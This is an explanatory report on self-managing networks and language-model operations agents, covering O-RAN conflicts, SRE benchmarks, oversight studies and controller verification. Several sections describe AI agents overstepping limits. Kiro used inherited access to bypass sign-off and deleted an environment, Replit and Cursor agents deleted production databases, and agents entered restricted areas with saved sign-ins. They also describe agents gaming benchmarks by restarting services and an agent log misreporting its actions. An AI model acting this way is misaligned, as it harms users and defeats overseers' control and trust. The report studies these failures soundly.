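A controller can let a conflict happen and restore the earlier settings once performance drops. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) write in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that existing O-RAN methods mostly follow fixed rules that either suppress an action or roll it back after harm. Rollback suits implicit conflicts because engineers do not need to know about the hidden link beforehand. But users experience the harm before the rollback, and when several applications have changed settings within a second, the controller may undo the wrong change.

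In the two-cell example, the load balancer already rolls back the energy saver's change when it wakes A. This restores the conditions that made the energy saver act, so the loop continues. A useful rollback would also have to stop the energy saver from putting A back to sleep before traffic had fallen.

Joint optimisation avoids this by making related decisions together. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) describes a design in which one rApp decides every 5 to 15 minutes which cells to switch on, how strongly they transmit and which users each one serves. An xApp only carries out the handovers. Such an rApp would calculate that the two cells carry 90% between them and leave A on.

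The drawback is that one program needs a model of everything it controls, and an operator can no longer replace the energy saver without replacing the load balancer too. If traffic surges just after the rApp has made its plan, the network may also not adjust until the next plan, up to 15 minutes later. Cinemre (2025) proposes a less centralised alternative, a scheduler that chooses which xApps run without retraining them. An operator could use the same idea to run an energy saver only at night, when one cell can usually handle the traffic of two.

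### Testing changes on a simulated copy

Engineers can check an application for conflicts before installing it by running it in an isolated test network and recording what it changes. They can then refuse combinations that interfere too much. Cinemre notes that O-RAN already requires training and validation before deployment, but conflicts can still appear when conditions change.

A network digital twin, a simulated copy that receives data from the real network, also allows tests during operation. Before the energy saver turns off cell A, the twin would predict 90% on cell B, and the controller could reject the change. The prediction is useful only if the copy stays accurate.

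Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, measured what happens when the twin is inaccurate. They simulated seven cells with 42 phones and two xApps that requested different transmission powers. The controller could choose any power between the two requests. With a perfect twin, following its recommendation gave the best result. The researchers then made the twin's assumption about the power of neighbouring cells wrong by 10 decibels, a factor of ten.

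A controller that kept following the faulty twin achieved about 53 Mbps across the network. A second controller compared the twin's predictions with measured results and, when the error grew too large, returned to the best setting it had already tried on the live network. It achieved about 64 Mbps. This protection requires little computation and no training.

The test favoured the second controller in some ways. The twin was accurate during a warm-up period, which gave the controller time to find a good setting, and the best setting stayed roughly the same afterwards. In a real network, a setting that worked at noon may be poor by evening. The researchers also chose the error threshold using the same runs they reported results on. Still, the experiment shows why an operator should keep checking a twin after its first validation.

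Belter and Głąbowski add that a twin can predict the effect of an action but cannot by itself determine whether the network should allow it. That decision requires a separate rule about acceptable outcomes and a program that enforces the rule while the network runs, which engineers call runtime assurance.

### TM Forum's levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the one for driverless cars. Its *Autonomous networks level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) explains the framework.

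| Level | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Displays information | Run the network manually |
| 1 | Carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up | Monitor, diagnose and decide |
| 2 | Carries out changes and helps to monitor and diagnose | Decide what to change |
| 3 | Monitors and acts, and helps with diagnosis and decisions | Oversee decisions and set goals |
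| 4 | Monitors, diagnoses, decides and acts in selected scenarios | Set the objectives and handle cases outside those scenarios |
| 5 | Does all of this in every scenario and sets its own goals | Have no required part in operation |

As Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out, level 4 applies to a scenario, not a whole network. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio equipment. In June 2026, for example, the Australian operator NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson obtained level 4 validation for managing atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens fixed wireless connections. Ericsson says the system predicts the problem, finds its cause and applies a fix without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". People still handle whatever falls outside that flow.

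### How operators support claims to level 4

Many claims rest on operators' self-assessments. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that 6% of operators reported level 4, while in Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* 20% reported level 4 or 5 "in select domains". Both results can be right, because an operator can reach level 4 in one task while the rest of its network is at level 2 or 3. In a TM Forum survey cited by Telecoms Tech News, only 21% of respondents rated their overall operations at level 3 or above.

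Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that 45 operators had used TM Forum's self-assessment tool. Telefónica used it to support its first two claims to level 4, according to TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025). At the end of 2025, the company counted 12 working level 4 uses in Spain, Germany and Brazil. These cover only part of its network, since it was still aiming for an average level of 3.75 by 2028, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026).

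Since 2025 TM Forum has also offered a validation service, in which assessors review an operator's evidence. By November 2026 it had awarded 53 level 4 certifications to 20 operators, up from 15 certifications at six operators, and 87% of the 53 went to operators in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

Validation is stronger evidence than self-assessment, but it is done by an association whose members include operators and suppliers. A validation can also be narrow in scope. One for Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, covers three of five categories of radio faults, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). DNB says these three account for 98% of everyday incidents. The remaining 2% could still include the hardest faults to resolve.

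Tests on a working network would be better evidence. In March 2026 TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think-tank, to add such tests to assessments in China. To judge human oversight, outsiders would also need to know how often the software chose a wrong fix and how often people had to step in, which a level does not show. In 2025 TM Forum publicised China Mobile's claim that it had cut major network faults by 80%, but the figure is the company's own and does not show how much of the improvement came from greater autonomy.

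Certifying scenarios separately also allows conflicts between them. An energy saver and a load balancer could each qualify for level 4 and still keep switching cell A on and off. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus, which found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed human reviewers from exception handling. But reviewers may never see the repeated switching, because each controller records a success. Operators could detect it by counting how often each cell changes state and alerting a person when the count is unusually high.

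## Language-model agents that operate infrastructure

The applications on a mobile operator's controllers change settings that their makers chose in advance. A language-model agent, which chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, can also write commands that no engineer foresaw. Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies offer such agents to the engineers who keep online services running. In tests on live systems, the agents often find a fault but seldom repair it when many faults occur at once. Experiments suggest that human reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes.

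### How an agent handles an alarm

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical incident. A service slows down just after a routine software release, setting off an alarm. The agent looks up what changed recently and which team owns the service. It then runs a few queries on logs, measurements and request traces (records of the programs a request passed through), preferring queries that would rule out some explanations. If the evidence points to the release, it proposes switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. If the agent is allowed to act, separate software first checks the change against the company's rules, then applies it to a few servers and reverses it if the service gets worse.

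Earlier automation could not do much of this work because the necessary information is in tickets, manuals and hand-over notes written for people. A language model can read them, but a manual may be out of date, and an attacker can hide instructions in a ticket or a log entry.

Bilal and colleagues sort agents into four rungs according to what they have permission to do.

| Rung | What the agent may do | Main harm from an error |
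|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search records and summarise them | Wasted time and missed signals |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries and name a likely cause | A convincing but wrong explanation |
| Planner-executor | Propose changes and apply approved kinds of change | An unsafe change or a late reversal |
| Closed-loop controller | Detect faults, make changes and check the result continuously, within fixed limits | Repeated unsafe changes that are hard to trace |

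An agent might blame a new release for a problem caused by a failing disk. If the agent is a copilot, an engineer reads a wrong summary and loses ten minutes. A planner-executor might remove the healthy release from every server, along with any security fix it contained, while the disk keeps failing. A closed-loop controller might do the same each time someone reinstalls the release. The harm from the same wrong diagnosis therefore depends on what the agent is permitted to do, whereas TM Forum's levels grade how much of a task the software performs.

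The rule that harm grows with permission is inferred from what each agent can reach, and Bilal and colleagues say they have not measured it. They reviewed 13 operational systems and classed one as a copilot, seven as analysts, five as planner-executors and none as a closed-loop controller. Five of the seven analysts were connected to production systems, while four of the five planner-executors had run only in controlled settings. No study tested the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, so there is least evidence about the agents whose errors would do the most harm.

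### Repairing one fault at a time

Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, let agents work on a running system instead of recorded data. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out several weaknesses in them. Most of the benchmarks' test problems involve a single fault in an otherwise quiet system. In both benchmarks, the program that creates the fault is visible, so an agent could find it and switch it off. An agent could also pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

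SREGym hides the fault-creating program from the agent and checks whether the system has really recovered. It has 90 problems, including disk errors, several faults at once, and metastable failures. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. Stratus was built for this work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. The table gives results from runs without distracting background faults.

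| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, on problems from the 2025 benchmarks | Both, on new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

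The last column covers only 13 problems, or 39 runs per agent. Claude Code's score on these problems rose to 48.7% when the researchers added distracting faults, which should have made the work harder, so chance probably has a large effect on these figures. Still, all four agents did much worse on the new failures than on the old ones.

In one metastable problem, Clark and colleagues set a timeout of 50 milliseconds and up to 30 retries, sent heavy traffic, and then briefly slowed the processors. The retries kept the system overloaded afterwards. On problems of this type, agents usually found the fault in the application's settings, but none identified both interacting causes. The longest outages at Microsoft and Amazon involved self-sustaining overloads, so the agents are weak on failures that operators especially need help with. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude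 Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk.

When agents diagnosed a fault correctly, they went on to repair it in 68% to 89% of cases. They also repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had diagnosed wrongly, either because a familiar remedy happened to work or because they saw that the fault remained and tried something else. Repeated attempts are useful on a test system, but on a production system each failed attempt is another change to a service that people are using. SREGym's headline scores do not count damage done during the repair.

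### Repairing many faults at once

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a steady stream of faults. They introduced about 60 in an hour into each of three applications, such as an online shop, and watched for another half hour. About six faults were active at a time, with peaks of 10 or 11. The agent received no notice of a fault, but every two minutes it could read the accumulated alerts and work for up to 110 seconds. It kept its notes from one session to the next.

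For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, a third for naming the responsible component and the faulty file or setting, and a third for repairing it. Tian and colleagues converted the total to a score out of 100. They also measured harm to users as a percentage of the harm in a run where nobody intervened. The table shows six of the 19 combinations of method and model they tried.

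| Method and model | Score | Faults repaired | Actions outside the affected services | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Fixed runbook, no language model | 33.5 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 111.0% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 10.4% | 85.6% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 34.9% | 100.8% |
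| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 0% | 80.7% |

A simple program that followed a runbook, a list of instructions for known problems, scored higher than 17 of the 18 combinations that used a language model. The exception, Keep-agent, groups alerts with fixed rules and calls the model once per session to diagnose the fault and plan a repair. These results suggest that a language model does better when ordinary software organises the evidence for it.

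No agent attempted an action prohibited in the benchmark, such as deleting the whole test system. But the ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, aimed more than a third of its actions at services outside the incident it was working on. In seven of the 19 combinations, users fared worse than if nobody had intervened. One method apparently made no changes and still scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other, so this measure can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to repairs. Small differences therefore mean little, but the 150.5% is well outside that range.

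The test was harder than ordinary operations. Tian and colleagues removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, so a correct repair that took longer earned no credit. In one run, Claude Code found the right service, tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety checks rejected, then restored the earlier version two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for the repair to take effect. The ReAct agent on Kimi K2.5 completely handled 16.7% of faults in runs with only five faults, compared with none in the full test, although the shorter runs differed in other ways too.

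Tian and colleagues limited each run to less than $8 and did not use the strongest models available by autumn 2026, so newer agents may do better. The scores show that agents are not ready to run such a system alone. Neither leaderboard includes a team of human engineers, so the scores don't measure how far agents fall short of the people who do this work now.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses press reports to describe a service interruption at AWS in December 2025. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working on a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that AWS normally required for production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, and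 Amazon replied that access permissions were at fault.

Amazon's reply explains how the deletion reached production. If Kiro had not had the engineer's access, a second person would have had to approve the change and might have refused. A human engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, much as an Amazon employee removed too many servers with one mistyped command in 2017. If permissions are the cause, Amazon should give agents narrower credentials and require a second person to approve their changes. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon tightened its review requirements after the outage.

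But permissions do not explain why the agent chose to delete an environment to fix a bug. Few engineers would consider that a normal first step on a production system, and an agent that treats it as one will propose it again. Correcting the permissions leaves the second approver as the only protection against that choice. If the agent's judgement is the cause, Amazon also needs a better model or a tool that cannot delete a production environment. Both explanations can be true, since the outage required a destructive choice and the access to carry it out.

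An experiment can separate the two factors by giving agents the same task with and without the suspected condition. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes such tests for other reported incidents. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. A report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing one database. When researchers recreated the situation, current models deleted the production data in about half of the sessions and in none of the 15 controls. In another case, involving a Medicare web portal, five models used a saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 controls.

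Agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. Access and other conditions therefore matter a lot, which supports explanations like Amazon's. But agents avoided the mistake in most runs under the same risky conditions, so their choices matter too. A company also cannot rely on a few successful trials, because an agent that makes the mistake in 18% of runs will still avoid it in five trials in a row about 37% of the time.

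### Chains of agents and shared mistakes

Companies also combine agents, for example by having one divide a task and pass the parts to others. Groups of agents can cause serious harm outside the company that runs them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe two effects that tests of a single agent cannot reveal. One comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026). In some hierarchies with a central coordinator, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more of the work. A company that measured only completed tasks would conclude that the longer chain was better.

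Lost instructions are one plausible reason. Suppose an engineer tells a coordinating agent to restart a service without touching its database. The coordinator passes on a shorter instruction, and the next agent shortens it again. If each hand-off has a 3% chance of dropping the restriction, the chance of losing it is about 14% after five hand-offs and 26% after ten. Engineers can instead enforce the restriction through credentials, so that the last agent in the chain cannot reach the database whatever its instructions are. Kiro's case shows that the conditions on access must be passed on with it, because the agent received the engineer's access without the requirement for a second person's approval.

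The other effect is that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj found in an experiment. This weakens a common safeguard, in which one agent checks another's work. For example, if each agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the checker instead repeats half of the first agent's mistakes, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

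Agents may share mistakes even when they use different models. In SREGym, a language model judges each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. To test this method, Clark and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and a human expert judge the same 100 diagnoses. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but the two models disagreed with each other on only three. GPT-5.4 must therefore have shared all 12 of Kimi K2.5's disagreements with the expert. If the models had made mistakes independently, they would have both been wrong on about two diagnoses.

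Clark and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that the questions matter more than the choice of model. The same figures also show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. The shared mistakes may come from the wording of the questions rather than the models, but agents that check each other using a shared list of instructions would have the same problem.

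### What an approval step catches

If agents cannot reliably check each other, a person has to approve at least the dangerous actions. To see where such human oversight fails, Wang and colleagues examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. They defined agents broadly, and 453 incidents involved systems that acted only with a user's participation, including many chatbots, while the other 242 involved systems that acted on their own initiative.

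An agent may skip the approval step, or the step may not cover the operation that matters. At a financial firm, an attacker disguised a request as routine administration, and an agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person whose approval it needs, as Kiro did. People may also approve requests without properly checking them.

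Stopping an agent once it has started acting is often difficult. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups on the same service, in nine seconds. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but could also delete production data. At an Australian telecommunications firm, an incident-management bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people saw a failure but had no time to prevent its effects, and in 54 of them the system was acting largely on its own.

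The databases contain only incidents that became public, and nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble or how many bad actions reviewers stopped. Wang and colleagues therefore do not estimate how common each failure is, and their examples of how approval can fail are not evidence that it usually does.

Experiments with reviewers provide more direct evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, that used an agent that browses the web and shows its steps. In the first study, participants could correct the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions, but 16 of 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. One participant asked for a pizza and read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The cart contained only two,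 and the order included food the participant had not asked for.

The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that stated the task's requirements. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions.

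The study reported its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster with the new interface (g = -0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, and judging a web search differs from judging a change to a network. Still, the results are a reason not to assess an approval screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

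Agents that operate infrastructure can also produce more reports than people can read. By the end of Tian and colleagues' test, one agent was filing an average of 152 incident reports per session, and each session lasted less than two minutes. Nobody can read reports that arrive faster than one a second. Simultaneous requests had already overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout.

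Some evidence also favours human involvement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone, but also a review of 106 experiments in which humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Both findings can be true because a person may improve a weak agent's work but make a strong agent's work worse. Approval is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the agent does not, for example that a customer is running an important event that evening.

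Engineers can help reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by asking for fewer approvals and showing better evidence. An agent could read logs and restart a test server without asking, while every deletion in production would require approval from two people. The approval screen should show the system's state from a source the agent does not control, so that reviewers do not depend on the agent's log. Wang and colleagues note that a prohibition in an agent's instructions is only a request that the agent weighs against others. A credential that does not permit deletion blocks it even if a tired reviewer misses a mistake.

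### Whether supervision erodes the skills it needs

Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise a bad change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI and argues that supervising agents gradually destroys this expertise. An agent asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Because it also does the investigation, they get less practice weighing evidence and forming their own explanations. They rely on shortcuts, and as their skills weaken they depend on the agent even more. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it.

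Some of the evidence comes from similar work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers also became less familiar with the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to fix. Other evidence is less direct, such as an early study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It does not show whether an engineer would miss a dangerous command. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite also concerns people who use AI for their own work. An engineer whose main job is to question an agent's proposals may get more practice in critical thinking than these people do.

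Direct evidence from network operations is missing. Bilal and colleagues identified 28 studies of language models in operations, and none was mainly about how people's work with such systems changes over a long period. Nobody has yet published a study in which one group of engineers works with agents for a year, another works without them, and both then handle an unfamiliar outage by hand.

Even if skills decline, better agents could still make the system safer. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day, 1% of them are harmful, and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones. A harmful change gets through about every two and a half days. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its changes are harmful, and the reviewer, now bored, catches just 20% of those, a harmful change gets through about every six days.

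In that example, however, the reviewer reads 5,000 proposals over 25 days to stop one harmful change, so a manager would be tempted to abolish the job. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how severe the remaining errors are, which the error rate does not measure. The SREGym results suggest that agents remain weakest on unusual failures with several interacting causes. Engineers who had spent years approving routine repairs would then have to handle the hardest outages with little practice.

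Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their technical skills, and that designers make people pause at important decisions. An operations team could, for example, handle some real incidents without the agent each month and record how long it takes, to check whether the team's skills are declining. Those repairs would probably be slower, so the team would have to choose incidents in which a delay does little harm.

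## Checking a self-managing network before and while it runs

A person who approves an agent's change usually looks at that change alone, but Amazon's outage in October 2025 happened because several reasonable steps occurred in an unlucky order. Engineers can check every possible order in advance if the controller follows fixed rules, at least in a simplified model of the system. Other methods check the system while it runs. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the world outside the controller, and some of the failures happened because those assumptions were wrong.

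### Why tests miss rare orderings

Each test run covers only one order of events. If two programs take ten steps each and can interleave freely, their steps can occur in 184,756 orders. With three such programs, there are about 5.6 trillion possible orders. Crashes, lost messages and retries add more.

Some of these orders are also very rare. Suppose a dangerous one occurs once in ten million updates. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a cloud provider that makes 100,000 updates a day should expect it about every 100 days.

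Testers are more likely to find bugs if they deliberately create difficult conditions. *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) describes Sieve, a testing tool for Kubernetes, which is widely used software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Sieve distorts a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares what happens with and without the distortion. It found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers, and developers confirmed 35 of them. A tool like this cannot show that no bugs remain.

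### A toy version of Amazon's race

Model checking replaces the system with a short description of its possible states and the steps between them. A program follows every possible step from the starting state and checks that each state it reaches satisfies an invariant, a property that must hold in every state.

A model of the race at AWS needs only two Enactors, the programs that update DynamoDB's addresses. The name that customers use initially points to plan 0. The slow Enactor checks that its plan, plan 1, is newer than the plan in use, and in a second step creates plan 1's records and points the name to them. The fast Enactor applies plan 3 in one step, then deletes the records of every plan at least two versions older in another. These four steps can interleave in six ways.

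| Order of steps | Plan behind the name at the end |
|---|---|
| Slow checks, slow writes 1, fast writes 3, fast deletes | 3 |
| Slow checks, fast writes 3, slow writes 1, fast deletes | None |
| Slow checks, fast writes 3, fast deletes, slow writes 1 | 1 (outdated but working) |
| Fast writes 3 before slow checks (three orders) | 3 |

The invariant is that the name always points to records that exist. The order of steps in the second row breaks it, and a model checker would print those four steps as a counterexample. The order in the third row leaves a working address, so a tester would probably not notice that the next clean-up would delete the plan in use.

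A model checker can handle much larger cases because many orderings of the steps lead to the same state. Two programs with ten steps each have only 121 combinations of positions (11 × 11), and the checker examines each state once. The programs' shared data multiplies the number of states, so engineers keep their models small, with a few plans instead of thousands.

One repair is to make the slow Enactor's version check and write a single indivisible step, which succeeds only if the plan in use is older than plan 1. When the name already points to plan 3, the write fails, so all six orders end with plan 3. Another repair is to prevent the clean-up from deleting the plan in use. On its own, this keeps the address from becoming empty but can leave customers on plan 1.

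In the toy model, comparing versions is enough. A real system needs both repairs, because a deliberate rollback points the name to an older plan, which the clean-up could then delete. The clean-up must also identify the live plan and delete the others in one indivisible step, because a write between the two actions would bring back the race condition.

A model covers only what engineers put into it. This one does not include a rollback record, so it cannot reproduce the fault that kept DynamoDB's address empty after the deletion.

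### Proving that a controller reaches its goal

An invariant is a safety property, which rules out bad states, but a program that never changes anything can satisfy it. Engineers therefore also want a liveness property, which requires that something useful eventually happens. AWS's Enactors violated liveness when they could not apply any later plan.

A Kubernetes controller compares the cluster's current state with a description of the desired state and acts to remove the difference. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail with a controller for ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. The controller has to create a network service, then a set of configuration data, then the servers. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts and finds that the network service exists. Its code treats this as a sign that the configuration data exists too,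 so the controller skips creating it every time it runs.

Anvil is a framework for writing controllers and proving that they do not get stuck like this. Its central property, eventually stable reconciliation, is a formula in temporal logic:

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here d is a description of a cluster, such as "three servers with these settings". desire(d) is true while d is what users want, and match(d) is true while the cluster fits d. The symbol □ means "now and at all later times", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula means that if users stop changing what they want, the cluster eventually reaches the state they last wanted and stays in it.

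A controller breaks the property if it never reaches the desired state, or if it reaches that state and later drifts away. If users never stop changing their description of the desired state, the formula requires nothing of the controller. But any description could be the last, so the controller still has to work toward each one that stays in place for long enough. The formula sets no deadline, so a controller that took a year to reach the desired state would also satisfy it.

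The first half of the proof shows that crashes and conflicts eventually stop. The second half shows that the controller then reaches its goal from any state that earlier crashes may have left behind. For this half, developers prove that the current attempt ends, that a new one begins, and that an attempt from the beginning succeeds.

Sun and colleagues wrote and verified three controllers with features comparable to widely used ones.

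| Controller | What it manages | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Lines taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | Coordination between programs | 1,134 | 8,352 | 950 |
| RabbitMQ | Messages between programs | 1,598 | 7,228 | 548 |
| Fluent Bit | Logs and measurements | 1,208 | 8,395 | 828 |

Each controller took about two and a half person-months to write and prove. The framework adds 5,353 lines of reusable proof and 7,817 lines that users have to trust. The researchers later added 28 features to the Fluent Bit controller, which took less than a day and about 19 changed lines of proof per feature on average. An ordinary team would probably need longer, because the researchers had built the tool themselves.

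The proofs exposed several bugs. The ZooKeeper controller could get stuck if it crashed while changing the number of servers. The established controller had a similar bug, which extensive testing with injected faults had missed because it occurred only with specific timing and workload. In the RabbitMQ controller, a naming rule copied from the official version gave two clusters' services the same name. The controller then kept changing the shared service back and forth, much like the energy saver and load balancer that kept switching a mobile cell off and on.

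### What the proof takes for granted

The researchers also tested the proven controllers. They found no bugs in 854 crash tests and one in 993 functional tests. The bug made a controller get stuck when a misconfigured ZooKeeper kept running but rejected all attempts to store data. The proof was valid, but it assumed a description of ZooKeeper's interface that left out this case.

This kind of gap may be common. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, by Gu, Tang and colleagues, examines 412 failures of programs that manage applications on Kubernetes. Just over half arose where the program interacts with something else, most often the application it manages. Developers who verify a controller therefore have good reason to test their descriptions of the applications it manages as thoroughly as they test the code.

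Anvil's proofs allow for any number of crashes and failed requests but rely on the assumption that these eventually stop. In a metastable failure, these failures may not stop, so such a proof would not have guaranteed that AWS's lease manager would recover. *Agar* (2026), which presents a method for predicting the performance of applications built from many small services, also notes that Anvil addresses correctness, not performance.

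The proof also assumes that other controllers eventually stop interfering. Anvil includes models of several controllers built into Kubernetes, but it can't rule out conflicts with a controller that nobody has modelled. *Kivi*, by Liu, Lim and colleagues, addresses this problem with a model checker that tries every interleaving of a cluster's controllers and events.

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026) applies these ideas to another part of Kubernetes. It presents a faster way for controllers to exchange messages, and uses TLA+, a language for describing systems in temporal logic, to verify that the cluster eventually runs the desired number of programs. This guarantee assumes that the whole chain of controllers keeps reconnecting, each time for long enough to pass messages from end to end. A single long network failure only delays the result, but the guarantee no longer holds if the connection always breaks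 before messages get through.

*Garen* (2026) addresses the gap between reading a state and acting on it. The paper analyses 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds many still unresolved. Maintainers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the system down or break older software. Garen instead makes reconciliation atomic, much like the indivisible write in the toy race. These rejections suggest that finding a bug is sometimes easier than getting a fix accepted into software that thousands of companies already use.

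### Where every packet would go

Engineers can calculate where every possible packet would go in the network that connects a cluster's machines. Each router has a forwarding table, which lists ranges of addresses and the next hop for each. A verifier groups all the addresses that the tables treat alike and follows each group from router to router.

In an invented network with addresses from 0 to 999, router A sends 0–499 to router B and 500–999 to router C. Router C delivers everything it receives. Router B delivers 0–449 but sends 450–499 back to A. The verifier can cover all 1,000 addresses by following just three groups, and it finds that packets for 450–499 circle between A and B. Ten test packets sent to random addresses would miss this loop about 60% of the time.

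To check a change before applying it, engineers run the same calculation on the tables as they would look afterwards. Predicting those tables is harder, because routers compute them by exchanging messages, and the result can depend on the order in which the messages arrive. *CB-VER* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether a property holds once the routers have settled. Engineers write a specification for each component, and the tool works out which components settle before others so that it can check the network piece by piece. The paper also proves the verifier correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which gives users more reason to trust its results. The tool was evaluated on benchmarks, not on a provider's live network.

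### Azure's West US outage, 23 July 2026

Microsoft's Azure cloud cut off its West US region while preparing to fix a single optical device, even though it already had an automatic safety check for network repairs. Programs inside the region could still reach each other, but traffic could not enter or leave. The data centre had two redundant paths to Microsoft's wider network, and the check was supposed to confirm that at least one would stay available.

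According to Network World, Microsoft's preliminary review suggested that the check had covered too little. After the check approved the planned work, the automation isolated additional devices and removed routes that the check had not assessed. A later review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), gives a different explanation. A defect in the program that calculates a repair's scope had expanded the job to every optical device on the data centre's outgoing connections. The check did examine these devices, but one at a time.

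If a data centre has two paths, A and B, it is safe to take either one out of service while the other remains, but taking out both cuts the data centre off. The check evaluated each removal separately because the designers had not expected a single request to include all of a data centre's devices.

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the check covered too few devices, Microsoft could run it again on the final list. If it judged each device separately, it would approve the final list too, and Microsoft would have to evaluate the network as it would be after the whole job. A packet verifier does this if it receives the same list of devices that the automation will act on.

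The outage was also hard to diagnose. The physical links and the routers' connections to their neighbours still looked healthy, and the symptoms suggested a routing problem between Azure and other companies' networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage to the repair, because the preparations for the repair had not finished. Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was therefore missing from the log of recent changes. An automatic rollback system detected the failed devices and repeatedly tried to restore them, but it needed the connection that the outage had cut.

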